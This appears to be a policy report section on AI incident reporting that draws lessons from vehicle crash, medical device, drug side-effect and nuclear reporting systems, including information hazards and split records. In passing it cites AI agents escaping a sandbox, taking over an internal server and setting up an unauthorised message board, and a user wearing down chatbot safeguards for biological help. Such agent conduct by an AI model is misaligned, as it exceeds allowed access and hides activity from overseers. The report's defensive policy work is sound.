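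In May 2026 Tesla released the previously redacted narratives of 17 robotaxi crashes. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduces the details. In six of the crashes, another road user hit a stationary Tesla. In two others, a remote human operator had taken over and driven the car into a fence or a barricade. Three months earlier, while the narratives were still redacted, Fortune (2026) had compared Tesla's robotaxis unfavourably with Waymo's. Because of the redactions, readers could not see that many of the crashes were not the software's fault, and other operators could not learn about a danger in remote driving that they might have wanted to know about.

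### The device reports that the FDA kept out of view

Medical device manufacturers normally file a report on each incident with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which puts it in a searchable public database. Under its alternative summary reporting programme, the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead. This saved work for manufacturers and the FDA, but the summaries did not appear in the database.

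In March 2019 Kaiser Health News reported that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden system since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions in 2016, fewer than 1% of the total, while the hidden one contained nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released data on about 5.7 million incidents going back to 1999.

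A report does not prove that the device caused harm, and many of these reports described malfunctions that injured nobody. The FDA had the data all along, so regulators could act on it, but surgeons and researchers could not and had little reason to suspect that the public record was so incomplete. An AI clearinghouse that withholds reports could at least publish how many it has withheld, combining categories when a small count would identify a company.

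### Whether to name the companies

Naming companies lets customers take safety into account and gives developers a reason to prevent incidents that would embarrass them. It also lets outsiders correct the record. For example, a business whose server logs show an unexplained intrusion can compare them with a reported incident much more easily if the report names the developer. Naming the company also protects other developers. If an anonymous record fits six companies, five of them fall under suspicion for something they did not do.

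Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, told NHTSA that some technical details may deserve protection but that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. According to Torque News, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Congress in 2023 that the redactions seemed to go beyond confidential business information. NHTSA replied to Consumer Reports and others that federal law bars it from releasing such information, but that it would keep reviewing what companies had marked as confidential.

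Opponents of naming point out that raw crash counts are misleading. Elon Musk has argued that Tesla reports more crashes because its cars drive more miles with these systems on, according to Carrier Management (2025). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, also says the data are insufficient to compare the safety of different systems. NHTSA agrees that its data don't rank companies by safety. It doesn't collect the mileage needed to calculate crash rates, and a company whose cars transmit more data will hear about more crashes. Ford, for example, learned of one fatal crash two weeks after it happened, from a social media post, according to Consumer Reports.

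The same problem would affect AI developers. If developer A reports 40 escapes in ten million hours of agent activity and developer B reports ten in one million, A has four times as many incidents but a lower rate, at four per million hours compared with B's ten. A receiving body could publish the hours alongside the counts, although NHTSA rejected a similar proposal about mileage because of the extra work for companies. Hours would not correct for differences in monitoring, because B might have found more escapes per hour by looking harder. Naming B could then discourage it from looking.

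The other main objection is that companies will report less if they expect publicity. This is a weak argument about crashes, which leave wreckage, witnesses and police reports, and NHTSA still receives thousands of reports a year from companies it names. The objection is much stronger for near misses inside a developer's own systems, which outsiders may never discover. Wei and Heim also cite evidence that firms keep less documentation when they fear it will be used against them in court, and this would damage even the confidential version of the record.

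A reasonable rule would therefore name the developer when an incident harms someone outside the company, and withhold the name otherwise. Under this rule, the public record would link OpenAI to the July breach, while the May escape would appear only as a warning to other developers. The receiving body could promise not to confirm that the warning came from OpenAI, but it should not promise that nobody would guess, because with so few developers, OpenAI's competitors probably could.

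## Keeping hazardous details out of public records

An incident report may be unsafe to publish even with the developer's name removed. A report that explains exactly how an agent got out of its sandbox could help someone get another agent out, but people who run sandboxes need some of that explanation to learn anything from the report. The receiving body therefore has to decide which details to withhold and from whom.

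### What an information hazard is

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Three of the forms he distinguished matter most for incident reports. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a skilled person needs to cause harm. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something that is already public, because it saves an attacker from having to search for it.

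An AI incident report could contain data hazards, idea hazards and attention hazards. Working attack code is a data hazard. The news that a certain kind of sandbox is easy to escape may be an idea hazard, even without the code. An official ranking of the most damaging published jailbreaks would be an attention hazard, even though anyone could have found each jailbreak.

Bostrom's definition of information hazards is too broad to serve as a rule for withholding information. His list includes embarrassment and a firm's loss of intellectual property to a competitor. He catalogued ways information can harm anyone, and did not try to weigh those harms against the benefits of openness. For a public record, it makes more sense to call a detail hazardous only if publishing it would materially help someone injure people or attack computer systems.

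This narrower meaning excludes most trade secrets, as well as facts that are merely embarrassing, such as OpenAI's decision to let a suspicious test continue in June. Some details, such as the exact settings of a company's monitoring software, are both hazardous and trade secrets. The receiving body should record each reason for withholding them separately, because a hazard may end when the company changes its settings, while a trade secret can last for decades.

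### What attackers and defenders could learn

Most of the hazardous details in a report have a safer substitute that defenders can use.

| Detail | Risk if published | What defenders can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| The exact inputs that got past a safeguard | Anyone can copy them | The type of safeguard that failed, and a private test for the same weakness |
| The location of an unfixed software flaw | Attackers can look for other systems that have it | A temporary precaution, such as switching off a feature |
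| Passwords or keys that an agent obtained | Anyone can log in | A private warning to the owner to replace them |
| Dangerous instructions that a model wrote | Someone may follow them | An expert's rating of how much they would help |
| Exactly what the monitoring software missed | Attackers can avoid detection | How long detection took, and what finally raised the alarm |

Some incident reports need little editing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) retells Anthropic's disclosure about the visa forms in a few sentences. This summary is enough to prompt other developers to check what their agents do when a practice page is missing, and it gives a criminal almost nothing useful.

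Authorities can also publish a precaution without describing the method it guards against. In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to limit communication between agents to intended channels and to use single-use infrastructure where possible. This advice could help a developer prevent an unauthorised message board like the one OpenAI's agents set up, but it doesn't explain how to build one.

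The design of the reporting form also affects how much hazardous detail a report contains. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's form focuses on identifying the product, including its software version, while the OECD's covers how people were using the system and how autonomously it acted. The OECD's details are usually safe to publish, but a version number could help attackers find vulnerable copies if the flaw is still open. Free-text answers are riskier still, because an engineer explaining a failure may include the steps to reproduce it. A separate box for those steps would make them easier to withhold.

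### Split records and the Traffic Light Protocol

A split record has a public summary and a restricted annex, which share a case number. Suppose OpenAI had reported its discovery on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal server. The summary could have recorded that the agents took over a server at an AI developer. The annex would have contained a description of the flaw in JFrog's software, which the receiving body could have moved into the summary once JFrog's customers had installed a fix.

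Everyone who receives an annex needs to know whether they may pass it on. Cybersecurity teams signal this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). A British government body, the National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre, created it in 1999, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, took over standardising it in 2015. The current version, in force since August 2022, has four labels.

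| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use for an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | A flaw that agents are exploiting now |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know | Signs that a hospital can look for in its server logs |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public | A test that developers can run on their own models |
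| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | General precautions, such as the October guidance, which has this label |

Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the source of the information can add its own restrictions, and recipients need the source's explicit permission to share it more widely. This suits security teams that rely on one another's goodwill, but it would suit a clearinghouse less well because the source is often the developer whose system failed. A developer could mark its whole report TLP:RED and prevent the receiving body from warning anyone. A law could avoid this by letting the receiving body change the label after hearing the developer's reasons.

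The labels also do not affect freedom of information laws, as FIRST acknowledges in a statement quoted in HKCERT's *New Traffic Light Protocol standard released after five years*. An agency that receives a TLP:RED report still needs a legal exemption, like those in California and New York, to withhold it from a journalist who requests it.

### Coordinated disclosure and its limits

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw tells the supplier privately, and the two agree on a publication date, often about 90 days away. The supplier releases a fix, and the details are published afterwards so that customers understand why they need it. If the supplier does nothing, the finder may publish anyway, which gives the supplier a reason to act quickly.

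AI developers already use this system for some flaws. Sidhu and colleagues read the published policies of 11 developers and found that Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI describe coordinated disclosure programmes. Eight of the 11 explicitly offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws. The survey covers only published policies, so it can't show how quickly the companies act on reports.

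NIST's *AI Incident Response* helps explain where the system stops working by proposing a distinction between attacks that compromise an AI system's security and harm from misuse or malfunction. These security attacks often exploit an identifiable flaw that a supplier can repair, but misuse and malfunction may stem from how the model learned to behave, which no one can patch in the same way.

Retraining a model usually makes bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it. Suppose retraining reduces a jailbreak's success rate from 40% to 2%. An attacker who tries 100 times still has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. The developer could block accounts after a few suspicious attempts, but the attacker could open new ones. A clearinghouse can't wait for a complete fix before publishing if there will never be one.

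A developer may also be unable to tell whether it has fixed the cause. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, argues that existing incident-response frameworks do not adequately address AI systems whose decision-making nobody can observe. It warns that organisations may not know how far an incident extends and may shut down more than they need to.

A weakness found in one model may also appear in rival models because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. Whoever finds it would then have to warn every affected developer before publishing. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and publication isn't safe until the last company has fixed the weakness.

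Open-weight models are the hardest case. The developer can release a safer version, but people can keep running the copies they have already downloaded. Waiting 90 days, or even five years, does not make the details of a jailbreak safe to publish while those copies remain useful. The receiving body could still ask hosting companies to stop offering the old version, and it could tell the public which uses to avoid.

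For all these models, a clearinghouse could publish a warning about the type of weakness after a set period, even if developers had not fixed it. It would release the method of exploiting the weakness only if tests showed that the method no longer worked on models in common use.

### Example: help with a dangerous biological task

Suppose a user wears down a chatbot's safeguards over a long conversation and gets help with a dangerous biological task. The developer's monitoring software flags the conversation two days later, and the developer closes the account. There is no sign that the user made anything. The developer sends a report to a national clearinghouse, which could divide the information as follows.

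| Recipient | What it receives | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The month, the fact that safeguards failed on a biological request, how long detection took, and what the developer changed | The receiving body, after consulting the developer and biosecurity specialists |
| Other developers | The type of safeguard that failed and a harmless way to test for the same weakness | The receiving body, with the same advice |
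| Government | The conversation and account details, for biosecurity specialists and, where the law allows, the police | Legislators, who name the agencies in advance |
| Nobody | A corrected or more complete version of the model's instructions | Legislators, through a rule that officials cannot waive |

The public summary would not name the organism or the technique, because even a well-known one could become an attention hazard if a government singled it out. It would also leave out the developer's name if the clearinghouse kept companies anonymous when nobody outside them had been harmed.

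Other developers don't need the biological details either. They could tell a model to keep a made-up code word secret, then check whether the same kind of conversation gets the model to reveal it. The clearinghouse could send this test through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members already exchange information about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons. It would have to contact developers outside the forum separately.

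At NIST's workshop in May, the forum warned against designing information-sharing arrangements that inadvertently trigger a duty to report. Companies might share less with their competitors if every warning could start a deadline for reporting to a regulator.

The last row of the table covers the assessment that a specialist would write after reading the conversation. An assessment would normally list the model's mistakes, but that list could be more dangerous than the conversation, since a reader could use it to correct the mistakes. The specialist should therefore record only a rating of how much the model helped. The government could keep the conversation in secure storage and delete it once the specialists and police no longer need it.

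California probably would not require the developer to report this case, because nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

A clearinghouse could adopt that test when deciding what to withhold, because hiding a textbook fact protects nobody. It would have to apply the test carefully, because a model might pick ten relevant facts out of thousands of papers and put them in the right order, and the resulting list could be hazardous even if each fact was public.

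### The risk that "hazardous" comes to mean inconvenient

Critics of secrecy can point out that the company best able to identify a hazard is often the one with the most to lose from publicity. Outsiders can't easily check a company's claim that information is dangerous without seeing the information. In July 2026, OpenAI could have argued that any mention of its agents' message board would help other agents build one. Omitting every mention of the board would also have hidden the fact that an OpenAI team had seen it in May.

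Cybersecurity offers some support for this concern. Shostack + Associates' *Lesson-learning workstream* describes a 2026 conference talk in which Adam Shostack and Adrian Sanabria argued that the industry learns too little because companies hide the details of their failures. It also lists a draft essay by Shostack and Tarah Wheeler, which argues that the use of classified evidence, which readers can't see, needlessly damaged the credibility of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel that examined major cyber incidents.

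Secrecy can also increase a hazard. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

Four safeguards would make the label harder to abuse:

- **Written criteria.** The receiving body publishes the grounds for withholding a detail and states that embarrassment is not one of them.
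- **Outside review.** An expert who works for neither the company nor the receiving body compares the full report with the public summary.
- **Expiry dates.** Each restriction lapses on a set date unless someone renews it and gives a reason. A restriction on a software flaw might last 90 days after the fix, while officials might renew one on biological instructions indefinitely.
- **A public count.** The receiving body publishes how many reports have withheld details, and on what grounds.

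Suppose a clearinghouse withholds details from 45 reports in a year: five for biological risk, ten for unfixed software flaws and 30 for trade secrets. Readers could tell from these counts that two-thirds of the restrictions protected commercial interests, but not whether a company had passed off an embarrassing fact as a trade secret. The outside reviewer needs to read the full reports to check that.

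California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, but lets them redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. According to the committee's analysis, developers must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

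The developer must keep the redacted text for five years, so an investigator can check a suspicious redaction later. But the developer decides what to redact without outside review, and after five years it may delete the text without ever publishing it.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act protects similar interests in incident reports but allows warnings, while the US federal guidance only recommends publication. California's annual incident summary must leave out anything that would compromise the interests that justify redactions, and the law doesn't require the state to count what it omits. The Office of Emergency Services could still include a count in its first summary.

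## How the World Health Organization pools reports of drug side effects

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, has pooled national reports of suspected drug side effects since 1968. Its database, VigiBase, is the largest of its kind and a possible model for an international AI clearinghouse. National centres send reports in a common format, and a foundation in Sweden searches them for patterns that no single country has enough cases to detect.

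### From thalidomide to 42 million reports

In the late 1950s and early 1960s thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe malformations in babies. Ten countries that already collected reports of side effects began pooling them in 1968 to prevent another such disaster, according to *VigiBase, the WHO Global ICSR Database System* (Lindquist, 2008).

Ten years later the WHO handed the technical work to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), a self-funding, non-profit foundation. UMC explains in *How to understand data on side effects* that it has no regulatory authority. Like NASA in aviation, it can't punish anyone for what it learns from a report. UMC says it has about 200 staff and supports more than 180 member countries and regions.

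VigiBase held 3.8 million reports in March 2007. By the end of 2025 it held about 42.4 million, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026). Around 70% of those reports arrived in the last ten years. Electronic reporting, stricter rules and the COVID-19 vaccination campaigns contributed to the growth.

### The path of one report

Suppose a woman in Belize develops jaundice after starting a new antibiotic, and her doctor suspects the drug. He reports the case to the national centre, which the health ministry or another authority sets up in each member country. Belize became an associate member in 2020 and a full member in June 2026, after connecting its reporting to the global system (PAHO, *Belize Achieves Full Membership in the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*). Belize uses VigiFlow, a web-based tool that stores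 reports directly in VigiBase, the global database. Larger countries can send reports from their own databases.

The report uses an international format called E2B, with standard codes for the drug and the reaction. The codes let a computer count "yellow skin" together with "jaundice", and recognise that two brand names refer to the same antibiotic. UMC maintains the drug dictionary, which had more than a million product records by 2007. Analysts can search it by active ingredient, brand, or form and strength.

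In the system Lindquist described, a report needed only four items: the country, a case number, at least one drug and at least one reaction. The software scored how completely the report gave other details, such as the patient's age, the dose, the dates and the outcome. UMC accepts incomplete reports because a busy doctor who leaves boxes empty may still have noticed a real side effect. California also requires four items in its AI incident reports, but a standard name for the model is not one of them.

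The same case of jaundice can be reported more than once, for example by both the doctor and the patient. Panajotovikj and Mestres looked for reports with matching details and reduced the 42.4 million reports to 39.5 million. Their method can mistake two patients with nearly identical reports for one, or miss a duplicate when two accounts of one patient differ.

### Who owns the reports and who may read them

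UMC describes itself as the custodian of the data, not its owner. Data protection laws and agreements between the member countries and the WHO limit what UMC may release.

| Reader | Access |
|---|---|
| National centres in member countries | All the data in VigiBase |
| Drug companies | Signals about their own branded products, and searches on request |
| People with a degree in a health profession | Access on request, for a fee |
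| The public | Totals on a website called VigiAccess |

The WHO opened VigiAccess in April 2015, as IP-Watch's *WHO opens its database of medicines side effects to the public* (2015) reported. Anyone can use it to look up a drug and see which reactions people have reported and how often. The site groups patients by age and world region, and leaves out individual reports, medical histories and country names. People outside the programme can read a complete report only if the country that supplied it gives explicit permission.

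This is much more open than the practice in nuclear power, where regulators share detailed reports with one another in confidence. But it is less useful to the public than it looks. UMC's *VigiAccess API* warns that the totals can't show which of two drugs is safer, because they don't include how many people took each one.

### How analysts find a signal

The WHO uses "signal" to mean a hypothesis that a drug may cause a reaction, with enough evidence to justify a closer look. UMC has searched for signals automatically since 1998 by comparing the number of reports that link a drug to a reaction with the number it would expect if the two were unrelated.

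The expected count is the number of reports for the drug, times the number for the reaction, divided by all reports in the database. Suppose VigiBase held 10 million reports, of which 2,000 named the antibiotic and 50,000 named jaundice. Jaundice then appears in 0.5% of all reports, so about 0.5% of the antibiotic's 2,000 reports should mention it:

expected = 2,000 × 50,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 10

If 40 reports mention both, analysts measure the gap with the information component (IC). *Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib*, a study of US reports, gives the formula:

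IC = log₂((observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)) = log₂(40.5 ÷ 10.5) ≈ 1.95

An IC of zero means that the number of reports matches the expected number, and each additional point means twice as many reports. An IC of 1.95 therefore means nearly four times as many reports as expected.

The two halves in the formula prevent false alarms about rare events. If analysts expected 0.01 reports and received one, the plain ratio would be 100, based on a single patient. With the halves added, the ratio falls to about three. Analysts also calculate a 95% interval around the IC and normally raise a flag only if its lower limit is above zero. The 40 reports of jaundice pass this test easily, but the single report fails it.

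Countries pool their reports because one country alone may have too few to detect a side effect. If ten countries had each received a tenth of the reports in the example, each would see four cases of jaundice where it expected one. The IC would be about 1.58, but with so few reports the lower limit would fall just below zero, and none of the ten would flag jaundice as a possible side effect. *Haemorrhagic event reporting with concomitant gemcitabine and warfarin* used VigiBase because few patients take gemcitabine, a cancer drug, together with warfarin, a blood thinner, so any single national system would have too few informative reports.

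After the software flags combinations of drugs and side effects, further filters pick out those most worth attention, and clinical experts read the underlying reports. When Lindquist wrote, more than 30 experts from around the world did this. UMC sends the resulting signals to the national centres, whose governments decide whether to change a label, restrict the drug or do nothing.

### Why a signal does not prove a cause

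Something other than the antibiotic may have caused the 40 patients' jaundice. If doctors prescribe the antibiotic mainly for liver infections, many of its users will develop jaundice whatever they take. News coverage can also prompt doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored. The IC compares reports with other reports, so it doesn't measure how likely a patient is to fall ill.

A signal is meant to prompt further investigation, which may find no sign of added risk, as happened with statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. In 2007 Ralph Edwards, Kristina Star and Anne Kiuru of UMC published an analysis of VigiBase that found disproportionately many reports of a condition resembling ALS, a fatal nerve disease, in people taking statins. The US drug regulator, the FDA, had also noticed more such reports than it expected, and examined 41 long-term clinical trials. It announced in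 2008 that nine of about 64,000 patients on statins had developed ALS, compared with ten of about 56,000 on a placebo. The trials gave no sign that statins raised the risk.

Other signals have more support. In a test of UMC's method that Lindquist cites, the medical literature later mentioned nearly half of the associations the software had found over seven years. This suggests that the software often finds things doctors consider worth writing about, though a mention isn't proof either.

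The search can also miss real problems when the rest of the database changes. COVID-19 vaccines account for 13.9% of all reports in VigiBase, and most of those reports arrived within a few years. Suppose two million vaccine reports joined the 10 million in the example, and 100,000 of them mentioned the same reaction. The expected count for the antibiotic would rise from 10 to 25, and its IC would fall from 1.95 to 0.67, even though the antibiotic's own reports had not changed. Analysts can avoid this by leaving out the vaccine reports, as Panajotovikj and Mestres did for much of their study.

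### How much goes unreported

Most side effects never reach any of these databases. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that, in the median study, doctors and patients had left 94% of side effects unreported. Some of the studies found somewhat higher reporting rates for serious reactions, but most of those went unreported too.

If people under-reported every drug and every reaction equally, the IC would change little, because the observed and expected counts would shrink together, though analysts would need longer to collect enough cases. In practice, countries report at very different rates. Between 2000 and 2005, New Zealand sent 718 reports a year per million inhabitants, while Cuba, still among the top 15 countries by this measure, sent 135. Countries also differ in what they send. Some national centres pass on every adverse event, and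 others only those they have assessed and consider suspicious.

There is less agreement on why people don't report side effects. *Vigilance News 36*, from the Swiss regulator Swissmedic, blames complicated paperwork and a lack of time in hospitals. Mikael Hoffmann, a Swedish physician, disagrees in *Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice*, an episode of the podcast Drug Safety Matters. He thinks campaigns for more reporting fail because a doctor's main concern is the patient in the room, and he would rather improve how doctors record side effects in the patient's electronic file. The equivalent for AI would be to draw reports from logs that companies already keep, so that engineers don't have to stop work to fill in a form.

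### Whether the model would work for AI

Several researchers want AI incident reporting to borrow from medicine. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a hybrid US system based partly on the FDA's, with mandatory reporting limited at first to a narrow set of severe events. The FDA's Sentinel programme, which monitors the safety of medical products, also began with narrow criteria and expanded later. Gailmard and colleagues would send reports of AI failures in medical devices through the FDA's existing channels, with cross-references for other agencies. Their proposal, like the similar recommendation in the California report on frontier AI, is for a domestic system, so pooling reports among governments would be a further step.

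The first difficulty is that a drug stays the same for decades, while a developer may change a chatbot several times a year. Suppose users send 40 reports of dangerous medical advice from one chatbot, spread evenly over ten versions. An analyst who treats each version as a separate product has only four reports on each, the same problem the ten countries had when they didn't pool their reports. If she combines the versions, she may blame the current one for a fault the developer has already fixed.

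An AI dictionary based on UMC's drug dictionary could get around this problem. It could list the developer, the model, the version and the product built on it, and analysts could search at whichever level had enough reports. Users often don't know which model they are talking to, so the companies that deploy it would have to supply that information.

Drug reports also come from many independent people. Among VigiBase reports that give the type of reporter, excluding those on COVID-19 vaccines, consumers wrote 41.2%, physicians 39.7% and pharmacists 13.9%. These people can notice a side effect such as jaundice without the manufacturer's permission or records. AI users can similarly notice when a chatbot gives them bad advice, but not when an agent escapes during a test. No statistical search would have flagged the escape that OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026, because it was one event at one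 company, so an expert should read reports like that on the day they arrive.

Statistics would therefore suit common harms to users, provided that enough people report them. The AI Incident Database contained only 1,200 incidents in October 2025 (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026). If one model appeared in 60 of those incidents and wrong drug doses in 12, the expected number involving both by chance would be 0.6. Even three such incidents, five times the expected number, would be too few to pass UMC's test. Reports about one popular chatbot could also be so numerous that they obscure problems with less popular ones, as the vaccine reports could obscure a problem with the antibiotic.

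Abraham and colleagues worry more that AI incident counts, like NHTSA's crash counts, mean little without a measure of exposure, or how much people use a system. California has this measure for self-driving cars because companies testing them there report the miles the cars drive. For faked videos, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

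VigiBase doesn't record how many people take each drug, so the lack of usage figures for AI models is a weaker objection to copying it than it seems. The information component (IC), the statistic used to screen VigiBase for signals of possible side effects, was designed to work without that number. But the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) can follow up a signal with sales and prescription data from many countries, and AI companies often don't publish comparable figures. A law could require them to give a clearinghouse the number of users or hours of use for each model, in confidence if necessary.

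Abraham and colleagues tried several statistical methods and concluded that none could classify AI risks reliably by itself. They recommend that experts use the numbers to judge whether a type of incident is rare, spreading or routine. UMC's clinical reviewers have a similar role, so this part of the medical system should transfer well to AI incident reporting.

UMC's role as custodian may also work for AI incident reports. A government that wouldn't give its reports to another country's regulator might entrust them to a foundation that can't fine anyone and needs permission to pass on the full text. But Lindquist acknowledges that the WHO programme relies largely on its members' goodwill, even though they have committed to contributing.

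The United States has been the largest contributor to VigiBase, with 954,000 reports between 2000 and 2005. The United Kingdom, the next largest, sent 116,000. More than a quarter of the reports in VigiBase also appear in the FDA's database. In January 2026 the United States completed its withdrawal from the WHO, and it is replacing joint work with direct agreements with other countries, according to AABB's *US Completes Withdrawal From WHO* (2026). If it also stopped sending reports, VigiBase would still receive cases from the rest of the world, where patients take many of the same drugs. A pool of AI incident reports would have more trouble replacing US reports, because a few American companies own the logs of most leading Western models.

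## How nuclear regulators share operating experience in confidence

Nuclear regulators exchange reports of incidents and near misses through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), part of the United Nations system, and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) run it jointly. The system is smaller and more closed than the WHO's database of drug side effects. It receives fewer than 100 reports a year. Specialists write and read them, and the public has no access.

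### Origins around the Three Mile Island accident

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody was hurt, but according to the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*, no other event has had as great an effect on nuclear regulation. A milder precursor had occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A relief valve stuck open, and operators who misunderstood what was happening cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered in time, but nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake 18 months later.

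INSAG's *Improving the International System for Operating Experience Feedback* (2008), by an advisory group to the IAEA, finds that precursors nearly always come before a serious accident at a nuclear plant. Reports of them are especially valuable to countries with only a few plants, which see few precursors of their own.

Sources differ on when the system started. NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020) dates it to 1978, before the accident, while IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations* gives 1980. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council*, which set out the rules in 1983, also mentions a trial that began in 1980. The NEA may have created the system in 1978 and started exchanging reports in 1980.

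In 1983 the IAEA opened the system to all its members with nuclear power programmes, and 37 countries were participating in 2022. An earlier list of 35 participants includes the United States, Russia, China, Iran, India and Pakistan, so governments that distrust one another can still share this kind of information.

### What countries report

Each country appoints a national coordinator, who decides which events would interest other countries. Reporting is voluntary, although a treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, obliges its members to share important experience through existing channels. Members still choose which events to share.

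The 1983 rules list eight grounds for reporting, including near misses. The table shows five of them with possible equivalents in AI.

| Ground for reporting | Nuclear example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A safety system has degraded | An emergency generator fails | Monitoring software stops recording what agents do |
| Design or operation is deficient | Staff follow a faulty procedure and disable a safety function | A wrong network setting gives agents a route to the internet |
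| The problem is generic | Minor incidents keep recurring, or could happen at similar plants | Agents escape in the same way at several developers |
| The event was close to a near miss | An incident has no significant consequences but could have been serious | OpenAI's agents get onto the internet in May |
| Something unusual happens outside | A flood exceeds the level the plant was designed for | Attackers break into a data centre that stores model weights |

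Under those rules, a country could send a short report within a month and follow it with a detailed one, normally within three months of the event. The NEA, which the rules call a "clearing house", had three working days to forward each report. It could also ask a country about an incident that the NEA had heard of elsewhere. The IAEA's current *IRS Guidelines* (2022) run to 70 pages.

A detailed report identifies the plant, its operator and the reactor type. It describes how staff detected the event, what may have caused it, and what they have done or will do about it. Today's reports also include an assessment of the danger, the root cause if known, and codes that let users search for similar events. Many have photographs and diagrams. This is far more than the four items California requires from AI developers.

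### From one plant to another

One case that the agencies summarised publicly for 2015–2017 involved corroded vent pipes on the fuel tanks of emergency diesel generators. These generators power a plant's safety systems if the grid fails, and a blocked vent can starve the engine of fuel. An invented example with the same fault shows how a report can lead to a repair in another country.

Suppose a maintenance worker in Slovakia finds on 3 March that rust has almost blocked one of these pipes. The grid has not failed, so the plant has not needed the generator. The plant tells the Slovak regulator, and the national coordinator realises that other plants of the same age may have similar pipes. She sends a short report by early April and a full one, with photographs and the cause, in June. The database emails its users when each report is added.

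Kataoka explains in *Operating Experience Feedback Activities in International Organizations* that Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority reviews such reports and uses the lessons in its inspections. An inspector could add vent pipes to a checklist and find the same rust at a Japanese plant. The inspector could then require the operator to replace the pipe, which the IAEA and NEA have no power to do.

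Germany gave this task to GRS, an expert organisation. Before the country closed its last reactors in 2023, GRS checked whether foreign lessons applied to German plants and drafted recommendations when they did, according to the IAEA.

The coordinators also meet every year to discuss recent events and choose some for further study. At their autumn 2025 meeting, countries gave more than 20 presentations on events at their plants (NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems*).

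### Why the public cannot read the reports

The agencies restrict access because they think plants and regulators disclose more when only other specialists will read their reports. Users receive passwords on a need-to-know basis and include operators, manufacturers and research institutes as well as regulators.

The 1983 rules created two levels of secrecy. An authority that received a "restricted" report could circulate it within its own country for official purposes. A country could instead mark its report "confidential", which limited it to named recipients unless that country agreed to wider distribution.

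The agencies control who reads a report, so it can name the plant. This avoids much of the difficulty of keeping a source anonymous when there are few candidates. An AI record restricted to regulators could likewise name OpenAI and give the technical details. If other developers could read it too, as nuclear companies can with these reports, OpenAI would have the same reasons for caution as with a public report.

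The public gets summaries of recent reports in a review that the NEA and IAEA publish every few years. The 2020 edition covers 246 reports, 62% of which involved human performance. One of its lessons is that experienced maintenance workers may compensate for small errors in an old procedure without noticing, whereas newer colleagues follow the procedure as written. Readers can use this lesson without knowing which plant it came from. But the review does not compare countries or reactor types, so readers cannot tell who has failed to learn from earlier events.

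Some information also becomes public by other routes. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, used restricted reports for a published study of events involving containment buildings, which are meant to hold in radiation. It also used the public reports that US plants file with their regulator. A country can therefore send the international system a restricted report on an event that its own regulator has already made public.

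### Scales, alarms and the operators' own network

The reporting system is separate from the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), although people sometimes confuse the two. The IAEA and NEA developed INES in 1990 to explain the seriousness of an event to the media and the public. It has seven levels, with Three Mile Island rated a five and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster a seven. An INES rating doesn't include what broke and why, which engineers at other plants need to know.

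Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, so that countries would quickly warn one another of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. It had 134 parties at the end of 2024. In tests that year, only 42% of emergency contact points confirmed receiving a message, down from 51% in 2023, according to the IAEA.

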